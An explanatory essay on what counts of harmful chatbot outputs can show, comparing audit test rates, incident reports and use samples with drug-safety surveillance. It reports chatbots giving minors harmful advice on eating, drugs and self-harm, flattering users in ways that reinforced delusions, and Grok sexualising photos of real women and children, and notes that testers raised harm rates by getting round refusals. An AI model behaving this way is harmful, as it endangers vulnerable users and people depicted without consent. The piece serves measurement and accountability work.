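# What third-party counts of harmful chatbot outputs can and cannot establish

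## Kinds of counts, and the drug-safety ideas used to read them

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Some of what the chatbots produce is dangerous or abusive, such as advice on self-harm, encouragement of a delusion or a sexualised picture of a real person. The companies publish little about how often this happens, so campaign groups, journalists and academic researchers do their own counts. They count harmful outputs, meaning chatbot responses that meet an audit's written definition of harm, or incidents in which someone says a chatbot did damage. Their figures come in three kinds, which headlines often fail to distinguish.

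### Three kinds of count

A test rate is the share of responses to an auditor's own prompts that the auditor labelled harmful. In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches and campaigns against online hate and disinformation, published a test rate for ChatGPT based on simulated child users. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses were labelled harmful, rising to 82% when the testers tried to get round refusals. ChatGPT gave one account, registered as a 13-year-old's, a zero-calorie meal plan, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). CommBox's *Fake friend* reports that CCDH labelled 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful in its earlier test of the same name.

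Academic groups also run tests, usually with a tighter script. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 simulated conversations with 17 chatbots. An invented user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined outside help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, and they kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 to 9.94 refusals, depending on the chatbot. The team measured this behaviour but did not call it harmful, because nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

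A report count is the number of incidents gathered from news, complaints, lawsuits or volunteers. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group, used a form on its website to collect accounts of mental harm linked with chatbots. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, screened 237 of these accounts and kept 185, about half from the affected people and half from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusional beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide. ChatGPT featured in 68%, which may simply reflect its market share. Databases built from news stories produce larger report counts. Researchers often use the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

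A use sample consists of conversations or outputs that real users produced. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to sexualise photographs of women and children. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images, classed about 65% as sexualised and from this estimated a total of just over three million sexualised images. Most chatbot use is private, so only the company, or outsiders it gives access to, can sample it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by a team partly from Claude's maker, Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations with automated tools and found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality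 in fewer than one in a thousand.

Readers can't tell which kind a count is from its publisher, since CCDH produced both the 41% and the 65%. Real conversations can also be unrepresentative. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically and excludes logs with no sign of delusion, so its percentages describe only that group.

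The kinds of counts also overlap. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single monitor entry covering about three million images. OECD's *ChatGPT Escalates to Abusive Language in Hostile Conversations, Study Finds* (2026) is also a single entry, and it exists because Lancaster University researchers ran a test. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Of the 12 matching entries, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests and three were composite stories, one of which was based on a company statistic. The total for the year is 12 if one counts entries, or between 10,014 and 110,025 if one counts the harms they describe.

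### Numerators, denominators and rates

A rate is the number of events (the numerator) divided by the amount of use in which they arose (the denominator), measured in users, conversations or messages. Incidence is the number of new events per person or per unit of use in a stated period. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given moment, regardless of when it began.

An invented chatbot has 10,000 users, who hold 200,000 conversations in March. Fifty of those conversations contain one harmful output each. The incidence in use is 50 / 200,000, or 2.5 per 10,000 conversations. With users as the denominator, the same fifty events come to 50 per 10,000 users, which is twenty times as large. Six users already have a delusion at the start of March, four more develop one during the month, and nobody recovers or leaves. The incidence of delusion in March is 4 new cases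 among the 9,994 users who did not already have one. Its prevalence on 31 March is 10 in 10,000.

Now a campaign group sends this chatbot 100 risky prompts and labels 40 of the responses harmful, which gives a test rate of 40%. Three users contact a helpline, which gives a report count of three. All these numbers can be correct, but nobody could calculate the 2.5 per 10,000 from either the test rate or the report count.

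Outputs are events, so incidence is the natural measure for them, while prevalence suits lasting states such as delusion or dependence. But Sharma and colleagues, like many others, use "prevalence" for the share of conversations with some feature, so it is better to check the denominator than to rely on the word.

Without a denominator, even the direction of change in a count can mislead. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which a chatbot responded badly to a user seeking support over self-harm rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought such support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Bad responses therefore rose by two thirds, while their share of these conversations fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's own figures, extrapolated to other companies' chatbots, but the same pattern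 can occur with any product whose use is growing fast. The same team explains that a raw incident count combines people's readiness to report, the amount of use and the frequency of harm per use.

### How drug safety divides the work

Drug regulators have dealt with incomplete reports and missing denominators for decades, and they do not expect one source of data to do everything.

Before a drug is approved, its manufacturer runs clinical trials, in which researchers typically give the drug to some patients and a placebo or another treatment to the rest. The researchers know who took what, and the comparison group shows what would have happened without the drug. But trials are small, with several hundred to several thousand patients, according to *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*, a page from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A side effect that affects one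 patient in 10,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a trial in which 3,000 patients take the drug.

After a drug is approved, doctors, patients and others can choose to send in reports of adverse events, known as spontaneous reports. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated in time with the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. The FDA stores these reports in its Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it says replaced an older database on 11 March 2026. FDA coders file each event under a term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary. Reports can come from any kind of patient, including kinds that the trials left out, and they can reveal an effect nobody thought to look for. They cannot supply a rate, according to FDA training slides, which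 add that publicity and a product's time on the market can influence reporting. Reports can supply a signal, which is a pattern that justifies investigation without proving a risk.

To measure the risk, regulators study defined populations. Insurance claims and health records show who received a drug and who later came to harm, including people who never reported anything. Reports of suicidal thoughts in patients taking GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, such as Wegovy, prompted the FDA (2026) to investigate. The reports were worth following up, but no number of them could have shown whether the drugs raised the risk. One study used the Sentinel System, the agency's network of claims data and health records, to follow 2,243,138 new users of either a GLP-1 drug or another class of diabetes drug. It found no added risk of intentional self-harm with GLP-1s, according to The Medical Letter.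 Pharmacy Times' *FDA Finds No Increased Suicide Risk With GLP-1 Medications* reports that 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients also showed no increase. The agency weighed both together with published studies, according to the Sentinel Initiative, and in January 2026 asked manufacturers to remove the warning from three products' labels.

### Which count resembles which

A count of reported chatbot harms is the counterpart of spontaneous reports in drug safety. Morrin and colleagues treat their count that way, calling it "preliminary signal detection" and making no claim to estimate prevalence or cause. The reporting system for chatbots is much less developed than the one for medicines. Many countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines, but Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, found no comparable requirement for chatbots, and most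 people have never heard of the websites that collect such reports.

A random sample of chatbot use comes closest to a drug study of a defined population, because it picks up events whether or not anybody complained. However, it counts outputs, while the drug study counts injured people. For injuries, the nearest equivalent is a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues that Reiter describes. They searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 for mentions of chatbots and found 38 cases of harm, in fewer than 0.1% of patients. This is probably an undercount, because a case was counted only if a clinician mentioned the chatbot in the notes. The study also can't give a risk per chatbot user, because its denominator is psychiatric patients.

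Test rates, the last kind of count, are more like the results of a laboratory challenge test than those of a clinical trial. Both are done under controlled conditions, but patients in a trial take the drug more or less as doctors will prescribe it. In a challenge test of the preservative in a face cream, a laboratory adds a known dose of bacteria and counts how many survive. That count is good evidence of how well the preservative works against that dose, and it allows a fair comparison with another cream, but it is no evidence of how many jars in people's bathrooms are contaminated.

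One chatbot has figures from both a challenge and a use sample. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. The researchers gave Ash CCDH's test prompts and labelled 6.2% of its responses harmful, against 18% to 52% for general-purpose models. They then audited 20,000 real Ash conversations and found three in which a user raised self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources. Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake, because the prompts also covered eating disorders and drugs, and because harmful content and a missing helpline number are different failures. The 20,000 also includes conversations in which self-harm never came up. In a random subsample of 600, clinicians found suicide or self-harm in six. At that rate, only about 200 of the 20,000 conversations would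 involve either, and three failures in 200 is 1.5%.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug manufacturer needs the regulator's agreement to change a tablet's composition substantially, but a chatbot company can replace or adjust the model behind a product overnight and keep the name. Using OpenAI's figures, Mengesha and colleagues put the rate of undesired responses in ChatGPT's self-harm conversations at roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. An annual figure for "ChatGPT" would therefore average three rather different products. Newer models are not always better. Six of the 17 models that Nepal and colleagues tested came out during the study, and in all five pairs of old and new versions, the new one stopped recommending outside help sooner than the old one did. Model changes also complicate report counts. Most of the harms that Morrin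 and colleagues could date began between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The cluster may come from that update or from growth in use.

The Sentinel study could identify two million new users only because prescriptions are recorded. A person can use several chatbots in a day without telling a doctor, and nobody outside the companies has comparable records of that use. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release.

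Chatbot harms also have no standard vocabulary like MedDRA, which drug-safety reporting uses to code adverse events. Two counts of sexualised Grok images used different definitions, although they covered largely the same images. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and reached a conservative 41%, while CCDH reached 65% by also including men and children and counting swimwear as sexualised. Reviewers can disagree even when they share a codebook. The paired clinicians who read the Human Line Project's accounts initially disagreed in about three out of ten reports over whether a delusion was present.

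An adverse event happens to a patient, whereas the consequences of a harmful output depend on who reads it and what they do next. Sharma and colleagues speak mainly of "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to do. In CCDH's ChatGPT test, a researcher read the responses and no child saw them. Output and harm are much more closely linked for Grok's pictures, because publishing a sexualised image of a real woman wrongs her whatever its viewers do.

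Finally, chatbot testers write prompts to see whether they will produce harmful outputs, whereas drug researchers don't try to cause the side effects they count. The wording of the prompts can change how many harmful outputs are counted. CCDH's figure for ChatGPT doubled from 41% to 82% when the testers changed their approach. Neither figure is the better estimate of what teenagers get from ChatGPT, because that depends on how often they raise such subjects and in what words, which the test did not observe.

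## Stating what the count is supposed to show

The same count can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial. Saying that other patients would also do better is an inference to a wider population. Calling the new treatment superior is a judgement that also depends on whether survival is the right measure, since side effects and cost may matter too. Similarly, "53% of responses were harmful" describes 1,200 ChatGPT responses, and people have based several kinds of inference and judgement on it.

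### The Fake Friend test

CCDH ran the test in July 2025 and published it in August in its report *Fake Friend*. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds in the United States: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each persona and used the 60 prompts in two ways.

The researchers first opened a free ChatGPT account for each persona and worked through its prompts in recorded conversations of up to two hours. They also improvised, and followed ChatGPT's suggestions when they thought these might lead to new harmful content. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they then sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times, using a version of GPT-4o meant to match the one in the app.

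The researchers read all 1,200 API responses and labelled as harmful any that could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third joined the discussion when the two disagreed. They labelled 638 responses harmful, or 53%. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse and 44% for suicide and self-harm. Of the harmful responses, 297 also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

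### Seven claims

People use counts like this one to support at least seven claims, which run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does Fake Friend supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The output can occur | One documented case, preferably reproduced | Yes |
| It occurs at a given rate under this test | A fixed list of prompts, a written definition of harm, and a label for every response | Yes, for one model through the API in July 2025 |
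| One product does worse than another | The same prompts, settings and labelling for both products | No, CCDH tested only ChatGPT |
| Things are getting worse | The same test on at least two dates | No |
| It happens this often in real use | A sample of real use, or test rates combined with each situation's share of use | No |
| People were injured | Evidence about actual people, such as health records | No, the children were invented |
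| The chatbot caused the injury | A comparison with what would have happened without the chatbot | No |

A claim in the table doesn't always depend on the ones above it. One well-documented death establishes that somebody died, without any rate.

A single harmful response is enough to support the weakest claim, that a model can produce such an output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a reproduced failure settles this question, while no run of safe responses can, because the next prompt might still elicit the output. OpenAI doesn't dispute that failures occur, and acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

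Fake Friend also supports a claim about the rate of harmful responses under its own test, though the margin of error is wider than 1,200 responses would suggest because they came from only 60 prompts. The rate depends heavily on which prompts were on the list. Only 36 of the 60 drew any harmful responses from the API, and 638 of the 720 responses to those prompts (89%) were harmful. None of the 480 responses to the other 24 were. If CCDH had left out ten of those 24 prompts, the same model behaving in the same way would have scored 64%. Adding ten more like them to the original 60 would have lowered the rate to 46%.

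The description of the count tends to change as people repeat it. A heading in CCDH's own report says that ChatGPT gave harmful responses to 53% of prompts, although the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful API response was 60%. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* turns the 60 prompts into "1,200 tested prompts", while *Why Parents Should Be Cautious*, an advice page for parents, refers to 1,200 conversations. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* applies the figure to "interactions with fake teen users". CCDH's description of the API test mentions no account age, so the wording of a prompt may have been the only sign that a child was asking. The 53% does not come from the recorded conversations, which did use a 13-year-old's account.

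A comparison between products needs the same test on each. Stamatis and colleagues later gave CCDH's prompts to several models, and their results support ranking those models on that list of prompts. The figures must also measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, which would be unacceptable in medicine but has close parallels in chatbot testing. In Fake Friend's API data, 53% of responses were harmful, while 60% of prompts drew a harmful response in at least one of 20 attempts. If an auditor scored one chatbot by response and an identical one by prompt, the second would look worse.

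Claims about change over time have the same problem. CCDH says that ChatGPT has not improved on eating disorders, because its 66% is higher than the 41% in a 2023 CCDH study. But as the report describes them, the older figure is a share of prompts and the newer one is a share of responses. The 53% from 2025 and the 41% that CCDH published in November 2026 would show that ChatGPT has become safer only if CCDH had kept the prompts, the interface and the labelling the same.

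### From a test rate to incidence in use

To get from a test to real use, one has to know how often people are in the situations tested, and what happens in all the situations that were not. Suppose we divide everything people do with a chatbot into n kinds of situation. Each kind i makes up a share sᵢ of all messages, and a message of that kind has a chance hᵢ of drawing a harmful output. Then

incidence in use = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

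A test rate is, at best, an estimate of one of the h's. The shares have to come from somewhere else.

Fake Friend would have reported the same 53% rate whether prompts like CCDH's were common or rare in actual use, but the number of harmful outputs would differ. For example, if such prompts made up a hypothetical 1 in 2,000 messages, there would be 500 of them in every million messages, and a 53% rate would give about 265 harmful outputs. If they made up 1 in 200,000, there would be five in every million, giving fewer than three harmful outputs.

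Those figures cover only prompts like CCDH's. Suppose another 5,000 messages in every million touch on the same subjects less directly, and 2% of the responses to them are harmful. That adds 100 harmful outputs per million. If prompts like CCDH's are the rarer kind, these milder conversations produce most of the harm, and a test made up of blunt requests would miss nearly all of it. So using extreme prompts doesn't make a test rate an upper limit on incidence. The test rate will usually be higher than the incidence, but multiplying it by the share of such prompts can still underestimate the total.

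*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of weighting and tries it on an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm, and about 5 in 10,000 queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were on that subject. Multiplying the two gives about 11 failures per million queries. For hateful and toxic content, the model failed on 4.9% of prompts, and the subject made up 14 in 10,000 queries, which gives about 69 failures per million. The failure rate for hateful and toxic content is roughly twice the rate for self-harm, but the estimated incidence is about six times as high.

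The multiplication works only if the test prompts resemble what people write in that situation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reworded harmful queries without changing their meaning, and the chance of a harmful response sometimes shifted by several orders of magnitude. The h in the formula therefore has to be an average over the wordings real users choose, and the rate measured on 20 prompts written by campaigners may be far above or below that average.

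OpenAI's published figure for suicidal messages can't simply replace the invented share. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. But someone who mentions feeling suicidal is usually not asking for the kind of advice that CCDH's testers asked for, and two thirds of CCDH's prompts concerned eating disorders or drugs. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own safety tests, which use deliberately difficult conversations, and says that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Kaur shows that low test rates have the same limitation, since even a test with no harmful outputs puts no upper limit on harm in real use unless something links the test prompts to real ones.

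Weighting by use also shows that "worse" is ambiguous. Yu and colleagues tested current models on invented conversations with American teenagers about mental health, then combined the results with estimates of how many teenagers use each product and how common each problem is. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave responses below the team's standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mostly because the team assumed that many more teenagers use it. A parent choosing a chatbot would care about the rate of substandard responses, while a regulator deciding which company to inspect first might reasonably care more about the burden. Yu and colleagues stress that the burden is not a count of harmed teenagers.

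### Injury and cause

A count can show that people were injured only if someone finds those people. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of news coverage from March 2026, found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. Such news stories are better evidence that the injury occurred than that the chatbot contributed to it.

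A chatbot may injure someone without producing any output that an auditor would label harmful. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbots and mental health, describes users who lose sleep, withdraw from other people or use a chatbot compulsively even though it writes nothing overtly unsafe. A test like Fake Friend, which labels one response at a time, would score those conversations as harmless.

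Showing that a chatbot caused an injury is the hardest step, and people often assume it without noticing. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida's attorney general cites a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT as an example of the danger to minors. The conversations may have contributed to the death, but people may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis, so the order of events doesn't establish the cause. In a 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration and not the primary cause of the psychosis.

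For an individual, the relevant evidence includes the chat logs, the medical history and what else was happening in the person's life. To find out whether chatbots raise the risk in general, researchers would have to compare similar people who used them more and less, much as the Sentinel study compared two groups of diabetes patients. Little of the existing research does this. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 articles, including conceptual papers, tests with invented patients and studies that correlate heavy or dependent use with psychiatric symptoms. Such a correlation could arise because chatbots make people ill or because people who are ill use them more. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the published reports on psychosis can suggest mechanisms, such as flattery that strengthens a delusion, but cannot establish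 that chatbots cause or worsen the condition. Fake Friend contributes a little by showing that ChatGPT could produce the kind of advice that a causal explanation of some injuries would require.

### The auditors' reply

Auditors can fairly object that they never set out to measure how often harmful outputs occur in ordinary use. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the Associated Press, "We wanted to test the guardrails" (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*). A smoke alarm that stays silent when an inspector holds smoke under it is faulty, however rarely the building catches fire. CCDH also had a standard to test against in OpenAI's own published rules, which prohibit its models from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The 60 prompts are good evidence that this safeguard often failed when tested, and the missing denominator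 is irrelevant to that claim.

Some legal claims are of this type too. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. A state can try to prove that a company's assurances were false without knowing how many failures occur per million messages. The private suits filed in the same week on behalf of people allegedly harmed by ChatGPT need evidence about those people.

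*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that the evidence needed for a claim depends on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed and what the alternatives are. It also suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each possibility the evidence leaves open. For a hypothetical service with a billion messages a day, the two shares used earlier give about 265,000 or 2,650 harmful outputs a day. Someone who thinks 2,650 is too many can call for a better safeguard without knowing which figure is right. This argument is strongest for advice that could help a user to die, and weaker for the milder responses that also count towards the 53%.

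Other decisions do depend on how often a failure occurs in real use. A company with limited staff has to choose which failure to fix first, and a government considering a ban on chatbots for children has to weigh the harm the ban would prevent against the help children would lose. In its report, CCDH warns technology executives not to dismiss its results as "rare misuse", arguing that the outputs are reproducible, statistically significant and easy to elicit. A failure could meet all three criteria even if real users almost never encountered it.

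Ahmed has also gone beyond safeguards and made a claim about real use, which the test did not include. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, quotes Ahmed describing "a consistent pattern of dangerous content being pushed to vulnerable people", including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) calls for laws that would make companies report regularly on how their safeguards perform in real-world use. Such reports would help to fill this gap.

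## Judging counts built from incident reports and complaints

The public usually learns that a chatbot may have injured someone from news stories, lawsuits and complaints. Three public databases collect these accounts. Their totals don't measure how much harm AI does, because they also depend on who noticed the harm, whom they told and who was collecting reports.

### How incidents reach databases and regulators

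Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 so that AI developers could learn from past failures, as the aviation industry does. Anyone can submit an incident, and an editor reviews it before publication. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors send in news articles they happen to come across, though some search for cases. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The top submitters are or were editors of the database, as Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights*. If one of them took a few months off, the count of new incidents would probably fall.

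The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) also accepts submissions from anyone, subject to review, and covers controversies as well as harms. One entry that Agarwal and Nene examined is about a company that trained its image generator on competitors' pictures, which is an "AI incident" only under some definitions.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database 1,460. The two probably draw on largely the same press coverage, so a good part of the sixfold gap must come from differences in how they collect incidents.

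Complaints to regulators don't depend on news coverage. In the United States, anyone can report a bad experience with a chatbot on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s fraud-reporting website. The FTC adds the complaint to Consumer Sentinel, a database for law-enforcement agencies, without verifying or resolving it. The public sees only summary statistics, so outsiders have to request the complaints themselves under freedom-of-information law. WIRED did so in 2025 and received 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT. Most concerned everyday matters such as cancelling a subscription, while a handful described delusions and other crises. The total of 200 is therefore far too high as a count of reported psychological harm. The actual number of people harmed is probably much higher than the handful who complained, because few people think of a consumer-protection agency in a mental health crisis.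 Keith Anderson of the FTC reported in 2021 that even among people who had experienced mass-market fraud, only 4.8% complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. For example, a 16-year-old might ask a chatbot about dieting for weeks, follow a dangerously restrictive diet that it wrote for her and faint at school. The first filter is detection. A teacher sees her faint, but perhaps nobody would have noticed if she had only lost weight slowly. The second is attribution, which requires somebody to connect the harm with the chatbot. Her doctor asks about meals, not chatbots, but her mother finds the conversation on her phone. Health systems also lack a standard way to detect when their own AI tools contributed to a safety event,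 according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*.

The mother takes screenshots before her daughter deletes the chat, so a record survives. Disclosure depends on whether the family tells a journalist, a lawyer or a regulator. If a local newspaper runs the story, a database captures it only if a volunteer sees it or the OECD's news platform includes that newspaper. An editor or a language model then has to decide that the story falls within the database's scope.

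Together, the filters can remove most events even if none is severe. The table starts with 10,000 hypothetical events and shows how many remain after each filter.

| Filter | What has to happen | Left if each filter stops 40% | Left if each filter stops 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody notices it | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Attribution | Somebody connects it with an AI system | 3,600 | 6,400 |
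| Recording | Somebody makes a record, which survives | 2,160 | 5,120 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | 1,296 | 4,096 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 778 | 3,277 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 467 | 2,621 |

With losses of 40% at each filter, fewer than 5% of events become entries. If the two columns described two equally common kinds of harm, the database would contain nearly six times as many entries for one as for the other, only because people notice and report it more readily. Mengesha and colleagues expect that acute, dramatic harms to articulate English speakers are the most likely to become entries, and slow harms to people in remote or marginalised groups the least likely.

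Some reports of harmful outputs go only to the company. In September 2025, researchers at CCDH used the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to collect harmful outputs from ChatGPT. They then reported the 20 worst separately through the form that OpenAI offers users in the European Union. After two weeks the account had received one reply, and it was unclear from the reply which report it answered, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test is good evidence of how little this user heard back, but it can't show whether anyone at OpenAI read the reports or acted on them. Staff may have handled them together because all 20 came from one account on one day. Outsiders can't count the reports that OpenAI holds, and a real user who hears nothing may not send another.

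### What drug safety has learned about reporting bias

Reporting bias is any difference between the events people report and the events that occur. Drug researchers can sometimes measure it by searching hospital or practice records for side effects and checking how many were reported. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported.

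Reporting rates varied too much between studies for that figure to be a reliable correction. If people report 6% of events, 100 reports represent about 1,700 events. But in the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of events went unreported, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 events. Nobody has a comparable range for chatbots, and there is no reason to expect it to be narrower.

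We also can't assume that people report the worst events. Hazell and Shakir found that in general practice a median of 95% of all drug reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones, but in hospitals the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites an Australian hospital that had reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions, so reporting rates depend a great deal on local habits.

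One reason for under-reporting is that patients often don't know that a reporting system exists or how it works, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. Under-reporting by health professionals is strongly related to their knowledge and attitudes, a 2009 finding that García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) revisited in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*. Chatbot harms may also go unreported because a person with a delusion is unlikely to report it as one. That may be why relatives, partners and friends supplied about half of the accounts the Human Line Project collected.

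Publicity can also inflate the number of reports. In 2007, the maker of the thyroid medicine Eltroxin changed the inactive ingredients in its New Zealand tablets but kept the active one. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the medicine in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage, it received more than 1,400 (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, BMJ, 2009). Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but nothing in the drug's chemistry could explain an increase of that size.

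Lawsuits have a similar effect. Lawyers sent in 88% of US reports of inflammatory bowel disease in people who had taken the acne drug isotretinoin, compared with under 4% of reports on all drugs (Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis, 2013). Such a surge also distorts disproportionality analysis, which compares a harm's share of one product's reports with its share of other products' reports.

Reports that follow publicity or a lawsuit can still be accurate. A news story about chatbots and delusions may help a family understand what happened to a relative months earlier, and lead them to report it. But a rise in reports after such a story doesn't show that harm increased at that time.

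The number of reports may also vary with a product's age. In 1984 J.C.P. Weber, who studied British reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers, noticed that they rose until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then fell, although doctors went on prescribing it. The usual explanation for this "Weber effect" is that doctors watch a new drug closely and stop reporting side effects once they are familiar. Hartnell and Wilson found the same pattern in US reports on such painkillers in 2004. But Hoffman and colleagues found that most of the 62 drugs they examined, all approved by the FDA between 2006 and 2010, did not follow it. So a decline in reports during a chatbot's third year doesn't by itself show that the novelty has worn off or that the chatbot has become safer. Chatbots also change so often that it is unclear from what date to measure their age.

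Duplicate reports inflate a count. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may each report the same drug reaction, and safety staff have to compare ages, dates and symptoms to work out that the reports describe one person. AI incident databases have the same problem because news outlets cover the same story more than once. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a death in March and the family's lawsuit in October as two incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues also ran their self-harm search on the monitor, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the topic, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

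The number of articles is an even worse guide than the number of entries. Richards and colleagues found that incidents in the AI Incident Database each have between one and 58 reports attached.

### Why reports can double while the rate falls

The FDA's guidance on its older database says that the reports "cannot be used to calculate the incidence of an adverse event", partly because the agency doesn't receive a report of every event. For chatbots, the relation can be written as

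report count = amount of use × incidence in use × share of harmful outputs that lead to a report

An outsider usually sees only the left-hand side. In the following invented example, the report count doubles in the second year even though the chatbot becomes much safer.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations | 20 | 12 |
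| Harmful outputs | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Share that leads to a report | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 600 |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

Dividing reported incidents by usage would not fully correct this. There were two reports per million conversations in both years, so the rate appears unchanged, but the actual rate of incidents fell by 40%. The remaining distortion arises because people became more willing to report.

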